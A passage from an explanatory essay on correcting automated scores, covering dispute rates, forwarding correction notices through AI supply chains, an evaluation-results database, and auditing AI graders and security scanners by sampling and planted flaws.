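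The number of disputes is hard to predict. On *Habermolt*'s platform, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion for them ever revised one, but much less is at stake there than in a job application. Equifax, by contrast, received about 765,000 disputes a month. A low number wouldn't prove the scores were accurate, since many applicants would not know they had been scored.

The most difficult objection is that producers often don't know who uses their scores. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations that supply, use or finance AI, but they warn that private deals are missing. Agents make the problem worse because they may choose a service while running, as Neumann and Singh note, so no list of contracts would be complete.

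A producer can, however, send corrections without knowing the whole chain. It can require anyone who requests a score to have an account, and log each request automatically. Each recipient can then forward corrections to its own customers. If every company forwards 95% of the notices, 81% will get through four handovers, but if every company forwards 80%, only 41% will. No notice will reach someone who copied a score from a shared file. The expiry date offers some protection in that case if it is copied with the score and the software checks it.

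### Scores that nobody disputes

When one language model grades another's answers, there is no scored person to complain about a mistake. The developer of the graded model may object to a grade that is too low, but has little reason to challenge one that is too high. Companies that choose a model because of its grades rarely see the answers behind them. Grades that are too high are therefore likely to go uncorrected for longer than grades that are too low.

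*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format for recording tests of AI models, which is close to a provenance record, and a public database with more than 200,000 results. Each record covers who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and whether a higher score is better. That last detail matters because a score of 0.31 is good on a test where lower numbers mean less toxic text, but poor on a test of coding. The record also shows whether the tester developed the model, since developers have an interest in good scores. Nobody can change a record after the database accepts it, so contributors have to correct or retract it openly.

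The database also keeps results that conflict. Different testers had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same test of general knowledge because they had used different testing software. Someone who saw only one of these scores would have had no reason to question it, and in such cases a second measurement may be the only sign that something is wrong.

The database automatically checks the format of a record but not whether the score is right, so somebody has to look for errors deliberately. A company that uses an AI grader could have people recheck 200 randomly chosen grades each week. If the grader is normally wrong 5% of the time, they would find about 10 errors and rarely more than 16. If an unannounced update doubled the error rate, they would find about 20. A second AI grader would be cheaper than people, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. When the checkers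 find a fault, the company should send correction notices to everyone who used the grades to choose or train a model.

Random rechecking works less well for a security scanner, because serious flaws are rare and a sample of 200 programs might not contain any. Testers can instead put known flaws into sample programs and count how many the scanner misses.
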